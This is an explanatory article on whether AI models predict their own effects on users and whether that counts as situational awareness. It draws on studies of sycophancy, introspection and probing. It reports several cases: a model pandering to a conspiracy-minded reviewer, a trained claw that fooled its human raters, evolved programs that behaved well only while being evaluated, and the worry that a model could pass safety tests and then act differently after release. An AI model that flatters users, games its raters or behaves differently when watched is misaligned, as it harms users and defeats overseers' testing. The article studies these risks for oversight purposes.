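# AI systems' predictions of their own effects on people: situational awareness and oversight

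## What it is for a model to predict its own effects on people

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and writes a continuation of it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and a person who reads their answers may reply, feel better, change her mind, or do something as a result. An *own-effect prediction* is a model's prediction of how a person will respond to that model's output. AI safety researchers care about this ability because a model's readers include the people who train and test it. *Situational awareness* is a model's knowledge of what it is and what circumstances it is in, which it can use when acting. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) puts own-effect prediction first in its list of what a model with high situational awareness would know.

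Suppose a user writes that her manager humiliated her in a meeting and that she has slept badly for months, and asks whether to resign tomorrow. The model has two draft answers. Draft A tells her that resigning sounds right and that she deserves better. Draft B agrees that the job sounds bad, asks how many months of rent she has saved, and suggests that she look for another offer before giving notice. In an own-effect prediction, the model might predict that after draft A she will thank it warmly and may well resign, and that after draft B she will be a little irritated but may then answer the question about rent.

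People do bring such questions to chatbots. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), a study by Claude's developer, Anthropic, sorted about 38,000 conversations in which users asked what to do in their own lives, and 26% of them concerned work and careers. Anthropic trains its models against *sycophancy*, the habit of agreeing with a user too readily. One of the company's examples is an answer much like draft A, telling someone that quitting tomorrow without a plan "sounds like the right call".

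### What the prediction needs

The model first needs some idea of what it will say. If both drafts are already written, it can read them. The task is harder if a developer asks, months before the user's conversation, how the model will affect people who want to quit their jobs. The answer then depends on which draft the model tends to write, and models are not very good at describing their own tendencies. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found, across nine evaluations, that models' descriptions of their own behaviour mostly describe AI assistants in general. A model could therefore correctly predict that draft A would please the user but wrongly predict that it would send her draft B.

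It also needs a model of the person. Draft A means something different to someone with a year's savings than to someone with an overdraft and two children, and the model can infer her situation only from what she wrote. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to isolate what a model infers about its user. They asked a model multiple-choice questions about the user in a conversation, covering 13 attributes such as education and gender. They then trained a method to compress the model's internal state into 128 numbers and insert them into a second copy that had never seen the conversation, so that the copy would give the same answers.

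The researchers could also edit the 128 numbers. In Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, pushing these numbers toward a different attribute value flipped 78% of the model's answers about that attribute, compared with 21% for the same kind of push on the raw internal state and 13% for a random push. The edits also flipped 37% of answers about attributes they weren't meant to change. In one illustration, changing the user's inferred income from middle to low moved the travel recommendations toward cheaper options. A similar edit might switch the job answer from draft A to draft B without any change to the user's message.

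The last ingredient is a causal link, and it is the one that makes the prediction about the model's *own* effect. A model might foresee, from the tone of her message, that this user will resign. That is a forecast about her. To get from there to an own-effect prediction, the model has to say how her response would differ under the other draft. Write P(r | h, d) for the probability of response r, given the conversation so far h, if the model sends draft d. The effect of sending A instead of B is then

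P(r | h, A) − P(r | h, B).

Suppose she would resign with probability 0.70 after draft A and 0.65 after draft B (invented numbers). The model can be right that she will probably resign, even though its choice of draft changes the probability by only 0.05.

Records of past conversations are an unreliable guide to this difference, because users who got an encouraging answer may be the ones who had already made up their minds and worded their messages accordingly. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot tell from transcripts whether Claude changed anyone's mind.

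Some systems make the causal link explicit. *Know You Before You Speak* (2026) includes a prompt that gives a model a therapy client's current state and the therapist's actual words, and has it predict the client's readiness to change after those words. Given different words from the therapist, the model would have to predict the client's readiness after those instead.

The closest match to the two drafts is the assistant in *Collaborative Theory of Mind* (Zeng, Das and colleagues, 2026). It writes a draft, predicts the user's reply, and revises if the predicted reply sounds dissatisfied, up to three times. The user sees only the final version. To train the predictions, the researchers also needed the user's replies to the discarded drafts, which they could collect afterwards because the "user" was another language model. A real person gives no reply to a draft she never saw, so the causal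 link has to come from experiments that randomly assign different answers to different people.

Zeng and colleagues also point out that a model should ask rather than predict when it lacks a fact that only the user has, because predicting her reply would mean guessing that fact. Draft B's question about rent is an example.

### Which effects, and on whom

"How will she respond?" covers several things, and a model can be good at one and poor at the rest:

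- her next reply, which Shekkizhar, Cosentino and Earle (2026), in *Beyond the Assistant Turn*, study by letting a model continue the conversation in the user's role after its own answer;
- her approval, such as a click on the thumbs-up button;
- her beliefs, for instance whether she now thinks her manager is the whole problem;
- her emotions, both that evening and a month later;
- her later actions, above all whether she resigns.

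Draft A probably does better on the next reply and on approval, but that says little about its other effects on the user. The Decoder's *"Daddy", "Master", "Guru"*, a report on Anthropic's analysis of 1.5 million Claude conversations, notes that in the rare cases where a conversation undermined users' ability to decide for themselves, they at first rated it positively. In those cases, even a perfect forecast of approval would not have revealed the harm.

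The best evidence on later action comes from the UK AI Security Institute. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung et al., 2025), 2,302 people in Britain talked with OpenAI's GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Two to three weeks later, about 75% of those who had received personal advice reported following it; the figure was 64.8% among those who had discussed careers. These are self-reports, and 59.5% of the control group, who had only chatted about hobbies, also reported following the chatbot's advice. The advice sessions therefore added about 16 percentage points, and a model that attributed the whole 75% to them would overstate their effect. Most people reported acting on the advice, but the advice sessions briefly lowered well-being and made no lasting difference to it compared with the hobby chats.

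The person who responds may not be the user, either. During training, a paid rater may compare draft A with draft B, following written guidelines to mark down flattery. An evaluator may have typed the message about the manager as a test. A developer reads the evaluator's results and decides whether to retrain the model or release it. These people may react to the same words in nearly the opposite way from the user, so the model's forecast depends on who it thinks is reading.

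A model's answers can also affect third parties who never read them, such as a partner who shares the user's rent or a friend the user would otherwise have called. The model gets little direct feedback about these people because they aren't part of the conversation. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) describes a five-day trial in which 992 people discussed their relationships with a chatbot. It reports that seeking advice from AI can influence how willing people say they are to seek it from other humans. Participants' sense of closeness to the AI depended more on repeated use than on whether the model tailored its answers to them. That would be easy to miss when reading a single warm, personal reply, which might suggest that tailoring was the cause.

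### Why training could teach it

Developers train a language model in stages. In *pretraining* the model works through an enormous quantity of text, cut into words and parts of words called tokens. At each point it assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, its *weights*, to reduce

−log P(next token | text so far).

Much pretraining text is conversation. When a forum thread contains a stranger's advice to quit and the reply from the person who asked, a model predicts the reply better if it has learned how people take such advice. Pretraining can therefore teach human reactions fairly directly. But it teaches how people respond to advice in general, since nothing in the thread marks the advice as the model's own.

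Developers then train the model further on chats with labelled user and assistant turns. Shekkizhar and colleagues note that this text includes both sides of the conversation, yet by default most of the models they tested rarely produced a user turn that reacted to the previous answer, even when that answer was correct. One likely reason is that developers mostly reward good assistant turns and don't train the model on the user's turns.

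*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* gives a model a more pointed reason to anticipate people. Raters compare pairs of answers, and developers fit a second model, the *reward model*, to their choices. In the usual version it gives each answer a score r, such that

P(rater prefers A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The developers then adjust the language model so that it writes answers with higher scores. The reward model is itself a predictor of approval, and the language model spends this stage learning to satisfy it. Any internal estimate of what a rater will like could help, and training would strengthen it.

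Could, but need not. Ngo and colleagues retell an experiment in which human feedback was supposed to teach a simulated claw to grasp a ball. The claw ended up between the camera and the ball, where it merely looked as if it were grasping, and the human supervisors rewarded it. This required no representation of the supervisors at all; a movement that happened to look right got reinforced. In the same way, a model could learn to write draft A out of habit, because agreement scored well, without predicting anybody's reaction. That a model pleases its raters is therefore weak evidence that it predicts them. (The rater is not always a person, by the way. To reduce sycophancy in relationship advice, Anthropic had a separate instance of Claude grade the answers.)

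### Stated, encoded and used

Many current models write intermediate text before they answer. Developers can usually read this *visible reasoning*, though the user may not see it. It can include a model's predictions of its own effects on the user, as when the model writes that the user will want reassurance and softens its first sentence. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) contains similar passages about what a user will appreciate. The researchers planted some of the reasoning themselves, so the passages illustrate such predictions but don't establish how often they arise unprompted.

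People inspect a model's visible reasoning, among other things, when they supervise it. An *evaluation* is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. *Oversight* is the wider term for how people check and correct a model, through feedback in training, tests before release, and monitoring in use.

Where an overseer finds a prediction matters a good deal. The simplest way to get one is to ask the model, "How will this user take draft A?" But the model may have made up its answer only when asked, and the prediction may have had no effect on which draft it chose.

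A prediction can also exist in the model's internal state without appearing in any text. Researchers look for such predictions with a *probe*, a simple program trained to read some property off the model's internal numbers. A probe can succeed even if the model has made no prediction. The user's message about her manager, for example, is full of angry words, and a probe could forecast her reaction from traces of those words alone. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) proposes comparing every probe score with a floor (what simple features of the input already predict) and a ceiling (what the full input could predict). If the probe scores 0.60, the floor is 0.55 and the ceiling is 0.80, the probe has gained 0.05 over the floor out of a possible 0.25, or one fifth. Garg revisited four well-known probing claims, including one about users' demographics, and concluded that the text itself largely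 explained some of them.

A model may not use information that its internal states contain. For truthfulness and sentiment, *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compared the internal direction that best detects the concept with the direction that best changes the model's output. The two differed in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept.

To show that a prediction changes the output, researchers have to alter the prediction and check whether the output changes. Holmov and colleagues came close to this, but they edited the inferred user, which feeds into the prediction, rather than the predicted reaction itself. Zeng and colleagues trained their assistant with and without practice at predicting replies, keeping the draft-and-revise loop the same. Practice raised the score from 77.8 to 79.6 in mathematics and from 47.0 to 51.1 in coding. Neither gap is much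 larger than the statistical noise, but the scores moved in the same direction in all six comparisons, and in mathematics the hidden revisions also improved the answers more after practice. Some of the gain could come from the extra training text rather than the predictions. Still, the results are decent evidence that predicted reactions can affect the output of a system built to use them.

### Predicting, causing and aiming

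A model can cause an effect that it never predicted. GPT-4o got people to act on its advice in the British trial, whether or not it foresaw that they would. A model can also predict an outcome that it can't bring about, such as that a user will stay in her job whatever anyone tells her.

Aiming requires more than either. Ngo and colleagues say that a system plans towards goals if it consistently selects behaviours by "predicting whether they will lead to some favored set of outcomes". Their clearest case is PlaNet, a planning program from 2018 with three learned parts: an estimate of the present state of the world, a model of how actions change that state, and a model of reward. It simulates many sequences of actions, forecasts where each leads, and favours those with the most predicted reward. The first two parts correspond to the model of the person and the causal link. Without the reward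 model, PlaNet could still forecast, but it would have no basis for choosing. It is much harder to establish whether a chatbot contains anything like the reward model, because nobody built one in as a separate part.

Zeng and colleagues built their assistant to aim, in a thin sense, at predicted satisfaction. It revises its answer until a fixed classifier labels the user's predicted reply as satisfied. In mathematics this is mostly harmless, because the researchers drew the classifier's rules from replies they had labelled by whether the answer was correct. Career advice has no answer key. If the resignation question went through the same loop, draft A would probably pass at the first attempt and draft B would probably go back for revision.

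To test whether an ordinary chatbot's predictions about a user affect its answers, a researcher would have to change the prediction and see whether the answer changes. Suppose the chatbot has been choosing a flattering draft, and the researcher tells it that the user despises flattery. If it still writes the flattering draft, the draft looks like a habit. If it switches, the prediction matters, but the switch alone doesn't show whether the chatbot is trying to please the user or to help her. Telling those apart takes cases in which the answer she would like differs from the answer that would help her.

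## Whether such predictions count as situational awareness

Ngo and colleagues treat a model's predictions of its own effects on people as part of situational awareness. Other researchers define the term differently, and under one definition a model could predict its users perfectly without being situationally aware. The disagreement is partly about words, but people who worry about AI tend to treat situational awareness as a warning sign, so it helps to know which predictions should count as one.

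### Four definitions

Pilots used the term "situational awareness" long before AI researchers did, to describe noticing what an opponent in a dogfight was doing and guessing his next move. Mica Endsley, a human factors researcher, formally defined it in 1995. *Situational Awareness*, a reference page from the engineers' professional body IEEE, sets out the three levels of her definition: perceiving the elements of one's surroundings, comprehending what they mean, and projecting what they will do in the near future. For example, a pilot sees another aircraft, realises that it is an enemy turning to get behind her, and expects it to be in firing position within ten seconds.

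A system's predictions of its own effects on people fit under projection in Endsley's definition of situational awareness. An enemy's next move depends partly on what a fighter pilot does, so a good projection includes how he will react if she turns. For a chatbot, the equivalent is predicting how the user will react to a draft reply. But Endsley's definition doesn't require the pilot to know which part of her forecast results from her own actions. If she correctly extrapolates the enemy's path, that is enough for projection.

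An account of situational awareness can also start from Endsley and exclude own-effect predictions. *AI Awareness* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) divides awareness into four kinds: metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), self-awareness, social awareness and situational awareness. It confines situational awareness to information that doesn't inherently belong to any one agent or social group. A self-driving car therefore rates "high" on situational awareness in its comparison and "no" on the other three. It classes awareness of the emotional impact of one's own outputs as self-awareness. On this scheme, a model that expects draft A to please the woman who wants to resign shows social awareness and self-awareness, but not situational awareness.

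Ngo and colleagues took their sense of "situational awareness" from Ajeya Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022). Cotra imagined a company training a model called Alex, largely on human feedback, until it could do scientific research by itself. She used the term for a cluster of skills that Alex would pick up during training, including making predictions about itself as distinct from the rest of the world, understanding who has power over it, and "understanding how your actions can affect the outside world including other actors". The last skill clearly covers an AI system's predictions of its own effects on people.

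Cotra places her examples on a spectrum of situational awareness. Computer-controlled video game characters are at one extreme because they give no sign of registering a world outside the game. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, could say that OpenAI had trained it but couldn't consistently predict text describing its own design and training, so she credits it with little awareness. She then moves on to laboratory mice, dogs and schoolchildren. Alex, her hypothetical AI, would be well beyond the schoolchildren and roughly comparable to a junior lawyer who knows that the amount he drinks at happy hour will affect whether he makes partner.

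A dog that waits until nobody is looking before it steals food seems to expect a scolding if it is seen and none if it isn't. That is a prediction about how a person will react to the dog's own behaviour, and it changes what the dog does. The dog makes this prediction without knowing anything about breeding, obedience classes or why people keep dogs.

Ngo and colleagues sharpen Cotra's idea by defining situational awareness as the skill of working out which general knowledge is relevant to oneself and one's present context, and applying it when choosing what to do. For example, most language models have learned that people dislike being contradicted, and a model shows situational awareness when it uses this knowledge to decide how to word its reply to a particular user. The skill comes in degrees, and researchers can test for it by observing behaviour. It probably requires the model's representation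 of the world to include the model itself, but it doesn't require introspection or consciousness.

The list describes what a model with *high* situational awareness would know. The ability to predict people's reactions does not by itself show that a model is situationally aware.

The narrowest of the four definitions comes from Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*. A model is situationally aware, on their account, if it meets three conditions:

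- it knows in technical detail how developers build, train, test and release models like itself, about as well as a human machine-learning engineer does;
- it can recognise which of these stages it is currently in;
- its knowledge of both is *self-locating*, meaning that it knows these facts are about itself and not merely about some system of its kind.

An example from philosophy illustrates self-locating knowledge. Brad Pitt wakes up with extreme amnesia and reads a newspaper story about the actor Brad Pitt. He now knows several facts about Brad Pitt, but he doesn't know that he is Brad Pitt. If the story mentions that Pitt must take a daily medication for a serious illness, he may feel sorry for the man, but he won't look for the pills until it occurs to him that the story may be about him.

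None of the three conditions concerns people's reactions. A model could predict every user's response and still fail to meet the conditions because it knows too little about how developers train models. There is some overlap, since raters and evaluators take part in a model's development. Predicting that a rater will mark an answer down as flattery draws on knowledge that the definition covers, whereas predicting that a user will be hurt does not. Berglund and colleagues wanted to anticipate models that pass safety tests because they know how the tests work and then behave differently after release, and ordinary users' feelings are irrelevant to that purpose.

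They also offer a formal version, in which self-locating knowledge shows up in what the model does:

knows(ŷ maximises R(y | x)) ⇒ M(x) = ŷ.

Here x is the input, R(y | x) is the reward the model would get for the output y, and M(x) is what the model actually outputs. The formula says that if the model knows that ŷ would earn the most reward, it outputs ŷ. "Knows" means only that the model answers yes when asked whether the fact is true, however the question is worded. The formula is attractive because it distinguishes a model that can recite a fact about models from one that applies the fact to itself, much as looking for the pills distinguishes a Pitt who has understood his situation from one who hasn't.

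But the formula also requires a particular motive. Suppose a model knows that a rater would give draft A top marks, but sends draft B because earlier training made it candid. The formula implies that this model lacks self-locating knowledge, even if it knows the marks are its own. Berglund and colleagues claim only that the idea can be formalised, not that their formalisation is a particularly good one. For a model's predictions of its own effects, a better requirement is that the prediction affects what the model does, in any direction.

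### Four criteria

No single definition says exactly when an own-effect prediction counts. Between them, though, they supply four criteria: *reaction*, *contrast*, *self-location* and *unprompted use*.

*Reaction* means that the prediction concerns how a person will respond. It comes from the top of Ngo and colleagues' list, and Cotra's phrase "other actors" also covers it. It leaves out plenty of other knowledge that counts as situational awareness. For instance, when Ngo and colleagues asked GPT-4 how an earthquake in San Francisco could affect it, the model answered that a quake might damage the data centres it relied on, which isn't a prediction about anyone's reaction.

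*Contrast* means that the prediction compares possible outputs. Cotra's wording implies this condition, because understanding how one's actions *affect* people involves knowing what would happen if one acted differently. Ngo and colleagues also imply it when they refer to both the behaviour that supervisors are looking for and the behaviour they would be unhappy with. A forecast that says only that the user will resign doesn't specify whether the model's answer would affect that decision.

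The requirement of *self-location*, that the model take the output to be its own, comes from Berglund and colleagues. It connects the prediction to a choice. A model may know that an assistant that sends draft A will please this user, but it can act on this only if it also registers that it is the assistant in the conversation. Self-location also brings in facts about the speaker. A user may react differently to "Stay until you have another offer" when it comes from a sister, a paid adviser or a chatbot. The user's mood three replies from now will also depend on what the model writes in the meantime, so the model needs some knowledge of its own habits, though models' knowledge of these habits is patchy.

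*Unprompted use* means that the prediction influences what the model does without anyone asking for it. Ngo and colleagues say they are mainly concerned with systems that robustly use information about themselves "without specific prompting". *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on these topics, also includes acting on one's knowledge in its definition. Every chatbot answers a prompt of some kind, so this criterion allows ordinary questions from the user and excludes only requests for the prediction itself or instructions to consult it.

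In a small test, Ngo and colleagues told GPT-3 that a reviewer would score its answer, and asked what it should say about the date of the first Moon landing if the reviewer was a conspiracy theorist. GPT-3 chose the answer that people never landed. This is a prediction about a person's reaction, and it compares two possible outputs. But the question specified the reviewer's views and the scoring, and practically prompted the model to pander. Ngo and colleagues explicitly decline to call GPT-3 situationally aware on this evidence, since its answers usually became incoherent under detailed questioning.

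A fact that a model has only read about in training can shape what it writes later, even if the prompt doesn't mention that fact. Berglund and colleagues trained GPT-3 further on descriptions of invented chatbots, one of which, Pangolin, answers in German. They then asked the model how Pangolin would respond to an English question, without mentioning German. The model failed when the training text gave each description in a single wording, but began to succeed when the text contained 300 paraphrases of each. The experiment doesn't demonstrate self-location, because GPT-3 was imitating Pangolin and was given no evidence that it *was* Pangolin.

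### Three cases

The first example is a video site's recommender, a program that estimates how likely each user is to click on each of several thousand videos and puts the ones with the highest estimates on her home page. If it gives a video about heart attacks a probability of 0.12 and one about gardening 0.08, it shows her the one about heart attacks. A click is a human response, though a minimal one, and the program compares its options by the response it expects to each. It also acts on that comparison every time she opens the page, without being asked.

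The program fails on self-location because nothing in it represents a recommender. Engineers connected its estimates to the home page, and if they connected the same estimates to another company's page, the program's calculations would stay the same.

In the second case, a researcher shows a language model a transcript in which a woman asks about resigning and an assistant replies with draft A. Nothing indicates who the assistant was. The researcher asks how the woman will respond, and the model predicts that she will be grateful. The same model wrote draft A the week before. The prediction may be excellent, and an outside observer might describe it as a prediction of the model's own effect. But the model is in the same position as Pitt with the newspaper. It compares outputs only if the researcher asks it to, and it has no decision to make that the prediction could inform.

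If the researcher adds a line saying "You wrote this reply", the model has the missing fact, but it may not use it. One test is to keep the transcript fixed, vary only the line about authorship, and see whether the forecast changes where it should, for instance in what the assistant is likely to say next. Even a good result wouldn't show that the model uses the fact unprompted, because the prediction would still be a response to a question. The same limitation applies to any benchmark that gives a model a finished conversation and asks what the person does next. Such a benchmark can measure how well models predict reactions, but a high score doesn't show whether they meet the other criteria.

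For the third case, suppose a user has written a eulogy for her father and asks a chatbot what it thinks. The chatbot's first draft opens with a list of grammatical mistakes. In its visible reasoning, it notes that reading this first will hurt her, so it moves the list to the end and begins with the passage about her father's allotment. The model predicts her response and compares two versions of an answer, even though she asked about the eulogy and not about her feelings. It also treats the answer as its own, since it rewrites the draft instead of only commenting on it.

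This case meets all four criteria if the prediction caused the revision and the model wasn't just following a habit of putting praise before criticism. A researcher could check this by having the user say that she is a copy editor and wants the errors first.

| | Recommender | Unlabelled transcript | Revised eulogy comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction | Yes, but only clicks | Yes | Yes |
| Contrast | Yes | Only on request | Yes |
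| Self-location | No | No | Yes |
| Unprompted use | Yes | No | Yes, if the prediction caused the revision |

Zeng and colleagues built an assistant that predicts the user's reply to a draft and revises the draft if the predicted reply sounds dissatisfied. This assistant falls between the recommender and the chatbot with the eulogy. It is a language model that revises its own drafts, but the researchers built the loop that determines when it predicts and when it revises. The loop therefore partly replaces the self-location and unprompted use of predictions that the assistant would otherwise need.

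Whether these cases count depends on the definition. The recommender arguably performs a narrow kind of projection in Endsley's sense. Cotra, and Ngo and colleagues, would probably count the chatbot's forecast about the eulogy as modest situational awareness. Berglund and colleagues would need more evidence, because a model can be tactful about a eulogy without knowing how developers trained it or whether it is still in training.

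### Three objections

A psychologist might call these predictions *theory of mind* and ask why the concept of situational awareness is needed. Chen and colleagues summarize theory of mind as the capacity to understand that others have their own beliefs, desires and emotions, and to use this understanding to predict and explain what they do. Expecting a grieving woman to be hurt by a list of errors is a clear example.

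The psychologist is right that predicting the reaction itself doesn't require a model to know what it is. But a model can have theory of mind while only observing others. The usual tests are stories about other people in which, for example, someone looks for an object in its old place after another character has secretly moved it. Li and colleagues report that GPT-4 solved about 75% of a set of such tasks, roughly a child's level, while a separate study of ten language models found that none could reliably pick out its own earlier responses. These are old models and the two tasks differ in many ways, so the comparison is limited, but it suggests that a model can understand other people without being able to recognise itself. Even Li and colleagues, who keep social and situational awareness strictly separate, don't think social awareness covers the impact of one's own outputs, so they add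 self-awareness to account for it.

Another objection is that any model of dialogue predicts what users say. A language model trained on chats assigns probabilities to the words of the user's next message based on what the assistant said before. If that counts as predicting its own effects on people, then every chatbot does so, and there is no need to test whether a particular one does.

Being able to make a prediction isn't enough, because the model may not make it when it matters. A researcher can paste draft A into a conversation, have the model write the user's reply a hundred times, do the same with draft B, and count the thank-yous. This gives an estimate of how the drafts' effects differ. But the researcher made that comparison, and the model may never have made it while choosing what to say. It can write the assistant's next word without working out the user's next message. The simulated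 replies also don't always depend on the draft. Shekkizhar and colleagues found that most models, with default settings, seldom wrote user turns that reacted to the preceding answer. Still, the objection is useful to overseers, who can extract such forecasts from almost any chat model, whether or not it has any situational awareness.

The most serious complaint is that a definition as broad as Cotra's makes the term empty. If it covers data centres, office politics, the psychology of raters and the feelings of the bereaved, then nearly any competent behaviour becomes a sign of situational awareness. The entry on the term at LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers write, notes that people even use it for how well human decision-makers understand the state of AI. Li and colleagues also warn that explanations become circular when researchers attribute every change in behaviour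 to situational awareness. Critics of the concept in aviation had long made the same complaint: investigators would infer from a pilot's wrong reaction that he had lost situational awareness, then use that loss to explain the reaction.

Endsley measured situational awareness by interrupting pilots during simulated air battles and asking them for their position, heading and altitude, and what they knew about the enemy. This measured what the pilots knew independently of whether they went on to win. Researchers can similarly measure a chatbot's forecast of the user's reaction separately from the answer that the forecast is supposed to explain, then change the forecast to see whether the answer changes too.

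The LessWrong entry mentions a narrower definition, on which situational awareness is roughly the ability to apply facts learned in training to one's present situation when the prompt doesn't supply them. An overseer ought to worry about a model that remembers reading that raters mark down flattery, and also about one that works out from a user's own message exactly which compliment will win her over. This definition would cover only the first, because everything the second needs is in the message.

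The complaint is right that a bare yes-or-no verdict on situational awareness gives an overseer very little information. A description such as "This system compares outputs by the reaction it expects and acts on the comparison, but has no representation of itself" is clumsier, but an overseer can learn from it what to check.

### Why the recommender matters anyway

By that description the recommender isn't situationally aware in the sense that worries Cotra, but it can still do a lot of harm. Suppose it shows the heart-attack video to a man who is slightly worried about his health, and he clicks. The site records the click, and the next version of the program, trained on that record, shows him more such videos. After a month he is frightened and clicks on little else, so the records make the recommender look very accurate. The program never had to represent his fear or its own part in causing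 it. Ngo and colleagues describe the general pattern, in which a model's outputs change what users believe and do, which in turn changes the data on which developers train the model. They think existing loops of this kind have small effects, but expect the effects to grow as developers train more capable systems directly on real-world tasks.

The harm here comes from the recommender choosing suggestions by the reactions it predicts, which doesn't require self-location. An overseer who checked only for situational awareness would therefore approve it. It would be more useful to ask which reaction the recommender predicts, how it uses the prediction, and what happens to similar users who get different suggestions.

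Self-location affects how far a developer can trust its own tests. A recommender has no concept of an audit, so it can't reason that it is being audited, but it might still *learn* to behave differently under audit. Ngo and colleagues cite an experiment in which digital organisms, simple self-copying programs, evolved to recognise when the researchers were evaluating them. The organisms stopped the unwanted behaviour during the evaluation and resumed it afterwards. They presumably didn't know they were in an experiment; those that behaved well during evaluations were the ones that survived. Similarly, if a company kept penalising its recommender for what it showed to a recognisable set of test accounts, the program could come to treat those accounts differently, but only after many rounds of penalties. As Berglund and colleagues point out, a model that knows what it is and how developers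 test systems like it could pass a test the first time it encounters it.

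## What models know about their own behaviour

A chatbot that advises people about their jobs can forecast its effect on them only if it has some idea of what it will tell them. The same model makes the forecast and writes the advice, so it may have an advantage over an outside observer in predicting what it will say. People often have this kind of advantage in knowing about themselves. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki et al., 2026) gives the example of hunger. You know that you are hungry without observing your own behaviour, while other people have to rely on outward signs. Philosophers call this *privileged access*. A language model has privileged access to a fact about itself if it knows the fact and an outside observer with the same behavioural data doesn't.

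Self-locating knowledge, which is knowing that a piece of information is about oneself, doesn't require privileged access, which is a way of learning about oneself that others lack. If Brad Pitt reads in a newspaper that Brad Pitt needs certain pills, and realises that the story is about him, he knows that he needs them, but the paper's other readers also know that Brad Pitt needs them. A model could read published test results, correctly take them to be about itself, and conclude that it gives in to users too easily, without learning anything its testers don't already know.

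### Model A against model B

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested models for privileged access by asking them about their own hypothetical outputs. For example, they asked what the second character of a model's output would be if it had to continue the phrase "Near the summits of Mount". A model that would write "Fuji" should answer "u". They asked for a property of the output, rather than the output itself, because otherwise a model could ignore the hypothetical and just continue the phrase. They also didn't let the models write out any reasoning first.

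The test runs as follows:

1. Record how model A actually responds to a large number of prompts.
2. Train A on 30,000 questions about its own responses, with the correct answers.
3. Train a different model, B, on the same number and mix of questions about A.
4. Ask both models about A's responses to sets of prompts that neither saw in training.
5. Swap the roles and have both models predict B.

The evidence for privileged access is A's advantage:

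(A's accuracy about A) − (B's accuracy about A).

Meta's Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's behaviour correctly 31.8% of the time, a difference of 16.7 points. When the roles were swapped, GPT-4o scored 49.4% on itself and Llama scored 36.6% on GPT-4o. Each model therefore had the advantage in predicting itself, whereas a model that was simply more capable should have been better at predicting both. GPT-4o's accuracy about Llama stopped improving meaningfully after 10,000 examples, at about 35%, so more data wouldn't have closed the gap.

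In a further experiment, the researchers took the GPT-4o that had learned to predict its own behaviour and trained it on 1,000 answers written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which also changed how it responded to other prompts. Without any training on questions about its new behaviour, its self-predictions matched that behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time. A model that had only memorised facts about itself should have kept predicting the old behaviour.

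Binder and colleagues suggest that the model may simulate itself, working out "Fuji" internally and then reading off the second letter. That would explain why the ability is so limited. Before the special training, models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. Even after it, they couldn't beat that baseline when asked about the sentiment of a film review they would write, or the name of the main character in a story. A model can perhaps work out a single word internally before it writes anything, but it probably can't do the same for a whole review or for career advice.

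The result closest to a model predicting its own effects on people is also negative. The researchers tested whether models could predict if Llama would switch its answer when the user replied "Are you sure?" Llama, trained to predict its own behaviour, was right 74.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, trained to predict Llama's, was right 76.5% of the time. Both clearly beat the 50% baseline, so Llama's yielding was predictable, but Llama had no advantage in predicting it.

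### Near-twins and shared knowledge

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) object in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* that Binder's models A and B were too different. Llama and GPT-4o learned from different data and tend to produce different words, so Llama's guesses may match Llama's behaviour better for that reason alone. A model almost identical to Llama would be a fairer observer.

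Song and colleagues therefore compared 21 open models, some of which differed only in the random numbers from which their training started. They gave the models no extra training and measured their preference between two similar sentences, one grammatical and one not, in two ways. The direct measure compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the sentences:

Δ_direct = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2).

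For the other measure, they asked the model questions about the sentences, such as which was better English, and compared the probabilities it gave to the possible answers. If a model can introspect, its answers should track its own direct preferences more closely than those of a nearly identical model.

How well one model's answers matched another's direct preferences depended on how similar the two models were, and the match was no closer than similarity predicted when both were the same model. A second experiment, on predicting words, gave the same result. The models answered most of the grammar questions correctly, so misunderstanding the questions doesn't explain the failure.

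This is strong evidence against introspection about language in models without special training. Binder and colleagues also found little introspection before training, so it doesn't refute their work, but it leaves open another explanation for their 16.7-point advantage. Repeating their test with a model B that closely resembles model A would show how much of the advantage comes from resemblance.

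Two more recent papers find a self-advantage without training models to predict themselves. In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) gave models tasks such as predicting a word a few places into their own answer, or predicting which side of an ethical dilemma they would choose after reasoning about it. On average, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021). *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that models' explanations of their own behaviour help an observer predict it more than other models' explanations do, even when the other models are stronger. Song's objection applies to both papers. Neither shows that a model has an advantage over a very similar model, because the first averages over other models and the second compares a model's explanations with those from different model families.

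Comparisons between models can also err in the opposite direction, by hiding a real advantage that a model has in predicting its own mistakes. If two models know the same easy facts and stumble on the same obscure ones, either could predict the other's mistakes from its own. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) tested this with probes that predict whether a target model will answer a question correctly, using either its own internal state or another model's as it reads the question. On the full set of questions, the probes did about as well with another model's internal state as with the target's own. But pairs of models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions. On questions where only one of the two was right, the target's own internal state gave an advantage of roughly 5% on factual questions and none in mathematics.

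Models can therefore contain some private information about what they know, but the researchers extracted it with probes, and a model may not be able to report it. The information is also about whether an answer will be correct, which is different from knowing how the model will treat a distressed user.

### A theory of assistants

*Strangers to Themselves* tests self-knowledge on behaviour that matters more to users, including sycophancy. In one of its nine evaluations, a model answers questions in various academic subjects, a user pushes back on its correct answers, and the researchers count how often the model abandons them. They then ask the model to estimate that rate for each subject. They score the estimates by their correlation with the measured rates, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none.

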